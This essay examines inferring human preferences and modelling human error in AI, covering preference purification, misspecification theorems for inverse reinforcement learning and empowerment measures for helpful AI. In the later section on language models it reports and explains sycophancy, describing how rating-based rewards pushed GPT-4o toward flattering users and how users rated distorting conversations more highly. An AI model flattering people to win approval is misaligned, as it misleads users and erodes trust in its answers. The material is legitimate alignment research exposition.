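
Economists have a version of this argument. They have traditionally judged a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which works badly if those preferences shift with irrelevant details. Many behavioural economists treat the inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This method, called preference purification, closely resembles inferring a reward function with a model of human mistakes.

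Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the method treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the agent's true preferences would emerge if we could correct the faults. Infante et al. see no psychological evidence for such an agent, and the philosopher Thoma (2020) calls their critique powerful.

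One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who were choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

The Allais paradox raises the same difficulty with some algebra. Imagine choosing between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. If r is the reward of a prize and r(0) is 0, this choice implies

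r(500,000) > 0.10 r(2,500,000) + 0.89 r(500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11 r(500,000) > 0.10 r(2,500,000). Now imagine choosing between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many of the same people prefer the larger prize, which implies

0.10 r(2,500,000) > 0.11 r(500,000).

The two inequalities contradict each other, so no single reward function would lead a rational planner to make both choices. But the contradiction doesn't show which choice to correct.

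Leonard Savage at first made both choices himself, although together they violate his own axioms. He then considered a third gamble, decided he preferred a certain $500,000 there too, and reversed his choice between the 11% and 10% chances. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think that his line of reflection leads to the one correct answer. Another proposal is to treat people as if they had misjudged the probabilities and correct for the error. Infante and colleagues reply that the experimenters tell people the probabilities, so it is hard to see what false belief needs correcting.

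A thought experiment about the idea of an inner agent starts with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. A second man, SuperReasoner, has all of Joe's feelings but also has perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, SuperReasoner makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye, and Joe has no hidden preference for anyone to recover.

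The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that regret can reveal what Joe really wants. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can say that he prefers fruit without imagining an agent inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Joe may regret the cake when he is full and in front of the mirror, worried about his waistline, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought only enough money for fruit. To count only his regret about the cake, we need to assume that he reasons better at the mirror. Asking Joe which moment represents his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when we ask.

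This reply is strong when regrets point both ways. It has less force if Joe regrets the cake everywhere, even at the counter with the fork in his hand. The poker player's wish to stop at £10 would also count for more if he still expressed it at the table on a Friday night. An AI could observe whether a judgement stays the same in different settings, but the view that stable judgements deserve more weight is still a normative assumption.

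Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. For example, energy companies sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. If we assume that people would rather pay less, we can call this a mistake because prices rank the tariffs from best to worst regardless of the customer's state of mind, whereas there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

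They also allow for cases where one person must decide for another. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor can adjust these answers to make them consistent enough to act on, without claiming to have discovered what the patient had wanted. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation. An AI could do the same with the woman's morning and evening orders, which would give it a workable estimate but no grounds for telling her that the evening orders were errors.

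Infante and colleagues suggest that economists who don't want to purify preferences find a standard that respects people's choices without referring to the preferences behind them. Their example is Sugden's opportunity criterion, which judges policies by people's opportunities to choose. They add that citizens who know their choices depend on the setting might still want public officials to respect those choices. A commenter on Christiano's essay similarly proposed that an AI should maximise a person's agency whenever their preference is unclear, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well.

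## How much a wrong model of people costs

Whoever supplies the missing assumptions will get some of them wrong, because nobody has a complete account of how people choose. Engineers can start from Boltzmann rationality and improve on it as psychologists learn more, provided that small errors in the model of people lead to only small errors in the reward function. If a small error can make the reward function completely wrong, that plan is risky, and so is replacing Boltzmann rationality with a rough model of bias.

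### Errors that do no harm

Whether an error matters depends partly on what the AI has to get right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses two standards. The lenient one requires the inferred reward function to agree with the true one only about which courses of action are best. The strict one requires it to rank every possible course of action in the same order as the true one.

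Suppose a woman likes coffee best, then tea, then no drink at all. She makes coffee on 60% of mornings, but she often forgets she has tea, so she goes without a drink on 30% and makes tea on only 10%. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that she likes coffee best, but wrongly infers that she prefers no drink to tea. This error makes no difference until the coffee runs out and the AI gives her nothing instead of tea.

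Skalse and Abate ask what an AI would infer from unlimited observation. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it is guaranteed to meet the lenient standard if, and only if, people take every available action at least occasionally and take the best one most often. The woman satisfies this condition, but the man with the crisps doesn't if he really wants to stop. Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of β. If the AI assumes perfect rationality, even the lenient standard allows no departure from it.

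*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating people's rationality can do severe damage, but it deals with limited data, so it doesn't contradict the result about β. Suppose one of two options, A or B, is better by 1, and an AI considers each equally likely to be the better one. If the person's β is 1, seeing them pick A once should raise the AI's confidence that A is better to 73%. An AI that assumes a β of 5 would jump to 99%. Both would reach the right answer after enough choices, but the one that assumes 5 would act far too boldly in the meantime.

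Combining different types of feedback creates a further problem. People may be good at saying which of two robot routes they prefer but bad at steering the robot themselves. Using a single β for both gives their steering too much weight, and more data won't necessarily correct this. The paper therefore recommends fitting β to real data for each type of feedback.

### Tiny errors with large effects

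The 2022 theorems show that an error in the discount factor, γ, is more damaging. If the AI assumes the wrong γ, even the lenient guarantee fails for all the usual models of behaviour. Because the lenient standard still requires exactly the same best courses of action, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would lead to a nearly correct ranking, but their next paper on the subject shows that this is not guaranteed.

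*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong a ranking is by the distance between two reward functions. It removes differences that don't affect the ranking, including overall scale, and compares what remains. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank everything in the same order, and at most 1. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading. Rewards of 0.01 for tea and −0.01 for coffee are numerically close to the same rewards swapped, but swapping them reverses which drink is better. Rewards of 1 and 100 for the same cup of tea are far apart but may lead to identical decisions.

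By this measure, the Boltzmann model is safe with exactly those people who behave as a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different wants would. If someone departs from the model in another way, their behaviour may still look perfectly Boltzmann-rational to the AI, but with a reward function very different from their real one.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under any continuous model, the inferred reward function can be as far from the true one as the scale permits, however small a departure from the model we allow in the person's behaviour. A model is continuous if a small change in what someone wants produces a small change in the behaviour it predicts, as is the case with Boltzmann rationality.

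For example, with β at 1, a nearly indifferent person who values tea 0.001 more than coffee chooses tea 50.025% of the time, and one who values it 0.001 less chooses it 49.975% of the time. They behave almost identically despite having opposite rankings, so a tiny error in the model is enough to reverse the inferred ranking. The mistake hardly matters here, because giving either person the wrong drink leaves them only 0.001 worse off. The distance measure does not reflect this, because it removes the scale.

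But there is a good reason to remove it, because an almost even split could also come from someone who cares a great deal but chooses almost at random, as a patient might when picking between two treatments without understanding either. The theorem is therefore alarming for people whose choices barely reflect what they want, but much less so for people who care little which option they get.

The result about γ is more worrying because it doesn't depend on anyone being nearly indifferent. If an AI assumes one value of γ and the person uses another, however close, the AI can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. The only condition on the environment is that the person's actions affect what happens.

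An invented loan shows the mechanism. Suppose borrowing gives a woman a benefit of 991 now and a cost of 1,000 at the next step, and her γ is 0.99. The loan is worth

991 − 0.99 × 1,000 = +1,

so with β at 1 she takes it about 73% of the time. An AI that assumes a γ of 0.98 looks for a reward function that also gives +1, and a benefit of 981 with a cost of 1,000 fits perfectly:

981 − 0.98 × 1,000 = +1.

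If the AI later plans for her with the correct γ of 0.99, it values the loan at 981 − 990 = −9 and tries to talk her out of it. Other reward functions that would do less harm also fit her choices, but her choices give the AI no reason to prefer them.

The error in the loan's value is large because the 0.01 error in γ is multiplied by a cost of 1,000. If the benefit and cost were each around 10, the same error in γ would change the loan's value by only 0.1. Errors in γ are therefore most dangerous when large gains and losses nearly cancel out, as they may in decisions about debt or surgery. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an AI is unlikely to estimate γ to within 0.01.

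Skalse and Abate also prove that if the probabilities a person uses to plan for the consequences of actions differ even slightly from the ones the AI attributes to them, the AI again can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. For example, the person may think a risky investment pays off one time in ninety, while the AI assumes they know the true figure of one in a hundred.

These results are about guarantees, which a single bad case can defeat, so they don't show that bad cases are common. Skalse and Abate accept that a more probabilistic definition might give milder results, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance could remove the worst cases. In the extreme, if only one event in the environment carries any reward, γ no longer affects which course of action is best. But the AI would have to be sure that it hadn't ruled out the true reward function.

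### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a bad case of their own. They prove that when people choose from a continuous range, such as positions on a slider, for any model and any set of observations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the AI gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. Every observed action is the one the person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

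Suppose a heating control runs from 0 to 1, and an AI's only observation of a man is that he set it to exactly 1. The AI infers that he likes the room hot. In fact he likes it cold, but he has an odd compulsion to push the control very close to 1. The range is so narrow that the compulsion hardly affects his behaviour overall, but the AI's one observation falls inside it. Constructing such a case requires knowing what the AI will observe and placing the compulsion exactly there. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right.

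Their positive theorem gives conditions under which a better model of people also gives a tighter limit on the error. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, which is 0 when they match. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward function, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

The divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters, so it doesn't matter if the model is wrong about situations they never encounter. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, which reduces the limit on the typical error by about 30%.

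The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as θ increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Ordinary behaviour can break this condition. Suppose a commuter turns left if she doesn't care about scenery, because that is the fastest way to work. If she cares a little, she turns right through a park, and if she cares a lot, she turns left to reach the coast road. Seeing her turn left is then evidence both that she doesn't care about scenery and that she cares a lot. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample in a small grid world.

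Hong and colleagues also assume that only one value of θ fits the data best, which excludes cases where several explanations fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object to this assumption and to the lack of any account of when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the difference between parameters, for the reason the tea and coffee example showed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three as limitations.

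Even where its conditions hold, the theorem helps only when the model is already fairly good. Suppose the man with the crisps would be better off by 1 if he left them. The Boltzmann formula with β at 1 predicts that he will eat them on 27% of evenings, but he eats them on 95%, a divergence of about 1.06. If the AI considers reward gaps from −3 to 3, c is about 0.045, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 47. This rules nothing out, because the largest squared error possible in that range is 6² = 36. The AI would infer a gap of +2.94 instead of −1, a squared error of about 15.5.

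The same thing happens with the discount factor. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence caused by a wrong γ is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and γ values of 0.5 and 0.6, the limit is 2. With γ values of 0.98 and 0.99, it is 200, although the two values are ten times closer together. The limit is proportional to the error in γ, as Hong and colleagues say, but it is far too high to be useful for someone who cares about the distant future. The two groups disagree less on this point than their conclusions suggest, because in both analyses a small error in γ can matter a great deal when a lot depends on what happens later.

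In experiments, the damage was milder. Hong and colleagues simulated people walking through small grids in which 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Reaching a distant goal was worth 3, stopping at a nearer point was worth 1, and lava in between trapped anyone who stumbled into it. Some underestimated how often they would stumble, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer point. The AI assumed neither bias and had to infer what the goal was worth. In all three layouts, its error grew gradually as the bias got stronger.

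Hong and colleagues then used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The AI had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and gave the AI a series of models of the players, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the AI located the pad.

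This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the AI had only one number to infer and its model improved by moving directly towards the true one. Real improvements may correct one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it out. Suppose going to a concert is worth 2 to a man, after allowing for the journey, and he overestimates both how much he will enjoy the concert and how tiresome the journey will be, each by 3. The errors cancel, so an AI that assumes he is rational gets the right answer by luck. A more sophisticated AI that corrects only for the first error subtracts 3 and wrongly concludes that he would be better off at home.

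### Larger, systematic errors

Most of the biases that psychologists have documented are more than tiny departures from Boltzmann rationality, so experiments in which the AI is plainly wrong about how people choose are more relevant to them than the worst-case theorems. The 2021 paper *Human irrationality* compared an AI given the correct model of a simulated person's bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. It reports that the harm from using the wrong model was much greater than any difference the biases made when the AI had the correct one, both in randomly generated environments and in a simulated driving task.

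One of its examples is a person in a grid world who looks only four steps ahead. The person walks to a small reward nearby because a much larger one is too far away for them to see. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one, since otherwise the person would have gone further, but an AI that knows how far ahead the person looks does not conclude this.

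The harm in this comparison came from being wrong about a person's mistakes, rather than from the mistakes themselves. This is a reason to model those mistakes, but only if the model is roughly right. The comparison may exaggerate the harm from the Boltzmann assumption, because it set β at 10, which treats people as very reliable choosers. A lower β would have made the AI less confident in its wrong conclusions, though the person would still have seemed to favour the small reward.

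Researchers are still working on guarantees for people who are not quite rational. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the AI choose the conditions in which it watches someone, as a laboratory might change the weight or friction of the objects a person handles. The aim is to infer a reward function that still works when the conditions change. If the person chooses optimally apart from a known amount of noise, the loss from using the inferred function falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of observation. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

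If the AI is wrong about how the person chooses, Villin and colleagues add a loss proportional to how far the person falls short of the optimum. This added loss may be negligible for a skilled machine operator, but it could be most of the total for the poker player, and watching him in more casinos might not reduce it.

A wrong model of people also makes an AI less useful when it already knows what they want and only needs to predict what they will do. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained AI agents to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Agents trained with copies of themselves came to rely on a partner who played as they did, and they coordinated much less well with people than with their copies. Agents trained with a model that imitated human players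 did better with real ones, even though the imitation was fairly crude and nobody had to label the players' mistakes. Even a rough model of people can be much better for prediction than assuming that they play well.

### What language models assume about people

Training gives language models an implicit picture of how people make choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether that picture is accurate in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They asked models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus to simulate and predict people's choices, and compared the answers with a large dataset of real decisions. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people choose whatever pays most on average, than to what people did.

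For example, a coin toss for £100 pays £50 on average, so the theory predicts that people will prefer it to a certain £40. Many would take the £40. This needn't be irrational in the sense used here, because the first £40 may matter more to someone than the next £60. A language model that expects them to choose the coin toss is wrong either way, but attributing every wrong prediction to human error would be a further mistake.

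Liu and colleagues suggest that people expect each other to behave more rationally than they do, and that the models have learned this expectation. If so, the shared psychology that might supply an AI's missing assumptions systematically overestimates how rational people are. An assistant that learned from it would tend to treat the poker player's losses as a considered choice, as a stranger might.

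Developers have since replaced all of these models, and it isn't clear how far the result applies to newer ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a range of language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, the larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, while in tasks about beliefs they often gave rational ones. But the experiments tested the models' own choices, and a model that makes human-like choices may still predict that people will be rational, just as people do. Centaur's results suggest that training can correct this error, since the underlying Llama model became much better at predicting people's choices after it was trained on real ones.

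Reward models can also contain a wrong model of people, because they treat whatever evaluators pick as what the evaluators want, apart from noise. Suppose users choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time, although most of them would be better off with the candid one. The reward model scores flattery only about 0.41 higher, but a language model trained to maximise that score will flatter people whenever it can, rather than 60% of the time, unless something else in the training holds it back.

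Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Early tests with users looked positive, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

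People rewarded flattery in single answers, but many users complained about the update. What people approved of one answer at a time therefore differed from what they wanted from the assistant as a whole, so rewarding flattery doesn't show that they wanted it. Like the woman who orders one thing in the morning and another at night, they gave conflicting judgements, and OpenAI had to decide which to act on.

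*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tension in ordinary use. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with a greater risk of distortion. The study measured potential harm, not actual harm, and the researchers' idea of a distorted value judgement is also a normative assumption. Still, if the researchers are right about even some of these cases, an AI trained on the ratings would learn to produce more of them, and collecting more ratings would only increase its confidence that people want them.

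## Whether knowing the world better removes the need to model human error

If an AI that knew enough about the world didn't need a model of people, getting that model wrong would matter less. In the case of the child and the fence, Cannell thought the AI could do without one, while the commenter thought it would still need a model of human error. A short calculation, which neither of them did, shows that each was partly right.

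### The fence in bits

Suppose a child on a landing can go into any of four rooms or, if there is no fence, head first down the stairs. If the child always ends up where it means to go, its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits without the fence (five outcomes) and log₂ 4 = 2 bits with it (four outcomes). So an AI that maximised the child's empowerment would remove the fence.

Knowing more about stairs doesn't change this. Even if the AI knew exactly which bones the fall would break, the comparison would still be 2.32 bits against 2. Channel capacity is a maximum over everything the child could do, including staying well away from the edge, so removing an action can't raise it.

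A longer horizon doesn't help by itself either. Suppose a child who falls can't leave the bottom of the stairs. After twenty moves, a child who never slips can still be there or in any of the four rooms, which is five outcomes again.

Cannell's answer starts to work when the AI adds up the child's power at each later step, as his formula does, along the course it expects events to take. Suppose the child has 2.32 bits for as long as it is on its feet, none after a fall, and a probability f of falling at each step. With γ at 0.99, the expected total without the fence is

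2.32 / (1 − 0.99(1 − f)),

and with the fence it is 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. If f is zero, the first total is 232 and the fence should go. If f is above about 0.16%, or one fall in roughly 600 steps, the fence should stay. So Cannell is right that a fence can increase empowerment in the long run. But f isn't a fact about stairs. A toddler and a ten-year-old may share a landing, with the same drop and the same gravity, and only the toddler needs the fence.

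The child's mistakes can also enter the channel capacity itself. Suppose that whichever room the child heads for, it falls by accident 20% of the time. Let t be the share of occasions on which it heads for a room, choosing equally among the four, rather than going down the stairs on purpose. Write h(x) for the entropy of an event with probability x. The mutual information between where the child heads and where it ends up is

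h(0.8t) + 2 × 0.8t − t × h(0.2).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about where the child will end up, and the last is the uncertainty that remains once we know where the child was heading. The expression reaches its maximum of about 1.65 bits when t is about 0.85. With the fence up, a stumble does no harm and the child has its 2 bits. On these assumptions, the fence is worth having if the child falls on more than about 7.5% of its trips.

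The commenter was therefore right that the AI must allow for the child's fallibility, since the fence is worthless to someone who never slips. Cannell was also right that the AI needn't work out what the child wants, because it is enough to know what proportion of trips end in a fall. The same applies to his other example, a person who binds himself in advance not to use an addictive drug, since someone certain never to relapse gains nothing by binding himself.

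### Power that people can't use

In the fence example, an AI that ignores people's limits undervalues a protection. Such an AI can also overvalue an option, such as a cryptocurrency fortune that a person can get only by working out what to type.

Suppose a safe has 10,000 possible codes and allows one attempt. The right code opens it and any other leaves it shut, so the channel capacity is one bit for everybody. The owner, who knows the code, can choose whether it opens, but a burglar who doesn't know the code has only a one in 10,000 chance of opening it.

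In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell proposes solving this difficulty by giving an AI a realistic model of itself, in which its future actions come from a physical computation with limited resources. He doesn't think it matters much for safety, because any powerful AI will have to overcome it anyway. That seems right for a selfish AI, which would otherwise misjudge its own prospects. But an AI that empowers people needs to know what *they* can work out, and a good model of its own limits doesn't include that.

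Cannell expects the self-model to help here too. He argues that a mind learns most of what it knows about minds from its own case, so it will use itself as the template for others until it has enough evidence to model them separately. People do this, and he links the habit to their known tendency to overestimate how similarly others think. The template would be least accurate where the AI differs most from the people it serves, as when an AI that rarely makes mistakes uses itself to predict what a toddler will do on a stair landing.

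### A measure that allows for mistakes

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, include people's limits in their measure of human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes the measure and tests it in a small simulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a theoretical paper, revises the measure and derives it from axioms.

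The AI in this proposal considers a wide range of goals a person might have, without any beliefs about what the person currently wants. A goal here is a set of states of the world that would count as success. For each goal, the AI works out how likely the person would be to succeed if they had it. This requires a goal-conditioned human policy, which is a model of what a person would do given a particular goal. The model can include forgetfulness, habits, false beliefs about other people and clumsiness.

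In the 2026 version, a person's capability C(g) for a goal g is 1 if they have already attained it. Otherwise,

C(g) = γ × (the expected value of C(g) at the next step),

and it is 0 if events come to an end without success. So C(g) is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.99³ ≈ 0.97. If their usual blunders mean they would get there only half the time, it is about 0.49.

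The person's power, in bits, is then

I = log₂ [sum of C(g)^ζ over all the goals g].

Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, like the passenger in a working lift. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliability counts for more. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has two goals, each with a capability of 1. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, has four goals, each with a capability of ½. If ζ were 1, both sums would be 2 and both people would have one bit. With ζ at 2, the second person's sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives zero bits.

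Why this formula? One of the axioms is that power over two unrelated parts of life should add up. If x₁, x₂ and so on are a person's capabilities at work, and y₁, y₂ and so on are those at home, their capability for a pair of goals is the product of the two. The sum over all pairs then splits:

sum of (xᵢyⱼ)^ζ = (sum of xᵢ^ζ) × (sum of yⱼ^ζ),

and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The axioms don't settle the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly because of a symmetry. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever a person does, the formula with ζ at 2 gives −log₂ k bits, exactly the opposite of what it gives someone who can bring about any of them at will. Power can therefore be negative, when chance decides and the person doesn't.

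The measure gives the owner of the safe more power than the burglar. Ignoring delay, the owner can either open it or leave it shut, and so has one bit of power. For the burglar, the sum is 1 + 0.0001², so his power is practically zero. An example in the 2025 paper makes the same distinction with two buttons that control a robot. If the robot has told a person which button triggers task A and which triggers task B, a person who uses them correctly has one bit. If the robot has decided what each button does but kept it secret, the person can only guess, and with ζ at 2 their power is −1 bit. It would be better for the robot to simply perform one of the tasks, which would leave the person with zero bits, and better still to label the buttons. Channel capacity would be one bit with or without the labels.

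Without the fence, the child who stumbles on the landing 20% of the time has a capability of 0.8 for each of the four rooms and 1 for the bottom of the stairs. With ζ at 2 and no discounting, the child's power is log₂(4 × 0.64 + 1) ≈ 1.83 bits without the fence and 2 bits with it, so the AI keeps the fence. With ζ at 1, the child's power without the fence would be log₂ 4.2 ≈ 2.07 bits, and the AI would remove the fence, at least if it considered only the present moment. Whether the fence stays therefore depends on how much the designers value reliability as well as on how often the child falls.

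Heitzig and Potham give a more drastic example than the fence, in which an AI decides whether to let someone have a pill that causes a permanent coma. Suppose a person who is awake can achieve the equivalent of 100 goals with certainty, and a person in a coma can achieve just one, staying alive. Possessing the pill adds at most one more. In this example, the AI scores each moment as −1 divided by the effective number of goals. A 101st goal therefore improves the score by about 0.0001, while a coma worsens it by 0.99 at every later step. With γ at 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. The calculation uses the probability that the person takes the pill, without distinguishing between taking it by mistake and on purpose.

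### What channel capacity assumes about people

The 2026 paper also proves a result that supports the commenter. The result covers a single choice among actions, with every possible outcome as a goal and ζ set to 1. If the person always picks the action most likely to achieve their goal, the new measure is at least as large as the channel capacity.

To prove this, let m(s) be the highest probability of outcome s that any action offers, and let Z be the sum of m(s) over all outcomes. A perfectly rational person has a capability of m(s) for each outcome, so their power is log₂ Z. The mutual information is the average of log₂ [P(s | a)/P(s)], where a is an action. Replacing P(s) with any other set of probabilities can't lower that average, so we can use m(s)/Z to get an upper bound. Each ratio then becomes Z × P(s | a)/m(s). No action offers s with a probability above m(s), so no ratio exceeds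 Z, and the mutual information can't exceed log₂ Z.

When the person makes mistakes, the new measure falls but the channel capacity stays the same, so the inequality can fail. In the safe example, the burglar's power is close to zero but the capacity is still one bit. Heitzig and Potham conclude that channel capacity corresponds, in a sense, to fully rational people. An AI that maximises it therefore still has a model of human rationality, one that treats people as more rational than they are. Designers could add some mistakes to the channel by hand, as with the stumbling child, but then they would be supplying the model of error themselves.

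### How many options to offer

Once the AI's model of a person includes mistakes, more options can leave that person with less power. Suppose an AI offers k options, each leading to a different outcome, to someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The outcome they are after has a reward of 1 and the others 0, so they pick the right option with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Each extra option is another goal they might attain and another wrong button they might press. Since C is the same for every goal, their power is

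I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C.

To find the best k, we set the derivative to zero. The first term contributes 1/k and the second −ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so

e^β + k − 1 = ζk, which gives k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β and ζ both at 2, k is about 6.4, and six is the best whole number. The person then picks the right option about 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits. With two options, the person would have 0.63 bits. The shopper with ten seconds to spare and forty yoghurts to choose from would have 0.02 bits, although the channel capacity is 5.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham say that an AI maximising channel capacity would offer as many options as it could.

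The formula gives the number of options to offer, but not which ones. An AI with no beliefs about the shopper's tastes has no reason to prefer one set of six yoghurts to another. The formula also counts every wrong choice as a complete failure, though a shopper who wanted strawberry may be quite happy with raspberry. When the options are similar, it probably underestimates the value of large menus. Someone could define broader goals, such as any fruit yoghurt, but the derivation above assumes that each outcome is a separate goal.

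The best number of options also depends heavily on β. If the AI thinks β is 3 when it is really 2, it offers nineteen options instead of six and leaves the person with 0.69 bits instead of 1.09. If it thinks β is 1, it offers two options and leaves the person with 0.63 bits. These losses are moderate, and they occur because the AI has the wrong model of the person, even though it knows exactly what each option leads to. Changing ζ matters as much. When ζ is 1.5, the best menu has about thirteen options, and the best menu grows without limit as ζ approaches 1.

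### How often to ask for confirmation

In the other worked example, a person wants a robot to do either A or B but names the wrong one by mistake 10% of the time. The robot can require the same instruction k times in a row before it acts. With k = 1 it obeys at once, and with k = 2 it asks for one confirmation. If the answers don't all match, the person and the robot start again.

Write ε for the chance of a slip. In any round, the person gets every answer right with probability (1 − ε)^k and every answer wrong with probability ε^k. Otherwise the round is void, with probability

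q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k.

A round takes k steps. Adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second and so on, each discounted for the time it takes, gives

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q).

With γ at 0.99 and ε at 10%, C is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. So k* = 2, the order plus one confirmation. The confirmation cuts the chance that the robot does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2% but adds a short delay. A more patient person would do better with more questions. When γ is close to 1, the best k is roughly ln(1 − γ)/ln ε, which is 2 here and 3 if γ is 0.999.

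The 2025 paper gives a best k of 3 for the same numbers because it doesn't discount the time taken by the successful round. The difference between one confirmation and two is too small to matter, and the more robust finding is that asking once is better than not asking. The calculation covers only the person's power when the robot fixes k. An AI that also cared about their later power would have another reason to hesitate before doing anything irreversible, because hesitating leaves the decision with the person for longer.

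Asking again works here because the slips are independent. It doesn't work for an error that consistently favours the same wrong answer. Suppose the poker player wants to keep his limit at £50, but on a Friday night he tells his assistant to raise it 90% of the time. If the assistant obeys at once, he keeps his limit on 10% of such nights. If it asks for confirmation, he keeps it on only 1.2%, because he is far more likely to give the wrong answer twice than the right one twice.

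These two results use random slips, but Heitzig and Potham's framework also allows other kinds of error. They sketch a fuller model in which a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a β that can vary with the situation. An AI with this model has a reason to ask people for decisions when their β is high, so it might ask the poker player on Saturday morning instead. That would help if Friday's order is the mistake, but his orders alone can't show that it is, just as the woman's dessert orders couldn't.

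### The simulation and the risks

The 2025 paper tests the approach in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door stands between the human and a green square, which is the human's goal. The robot can fetch the key and open the door, but it doesn't know the goal. It treats every open square as a place the human might want to reach.

The researchers first trained the simulated human to reach each possible goal square in turn, which gave the robot its goal-conditioned policy. They then held that policy fixed and trained the robot to increase the human's power, with ζ at 2 and both discount factors at 0.99. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

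This shows that an AI can learn a useful sequence of actions from the measure without being told the goal, but not that allowing for human error made any difference. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper that also opened a door and moved aside, though it had no model of the leader's mistakes. A sharper test would give the simulated human a bias that makes some option dangerous, as the stairs are for the toddler, and compare robots that model the bias with robots that don't. Heitzig and Potham call the experiment a proof of concept and say that tests with real people are crucially needed.

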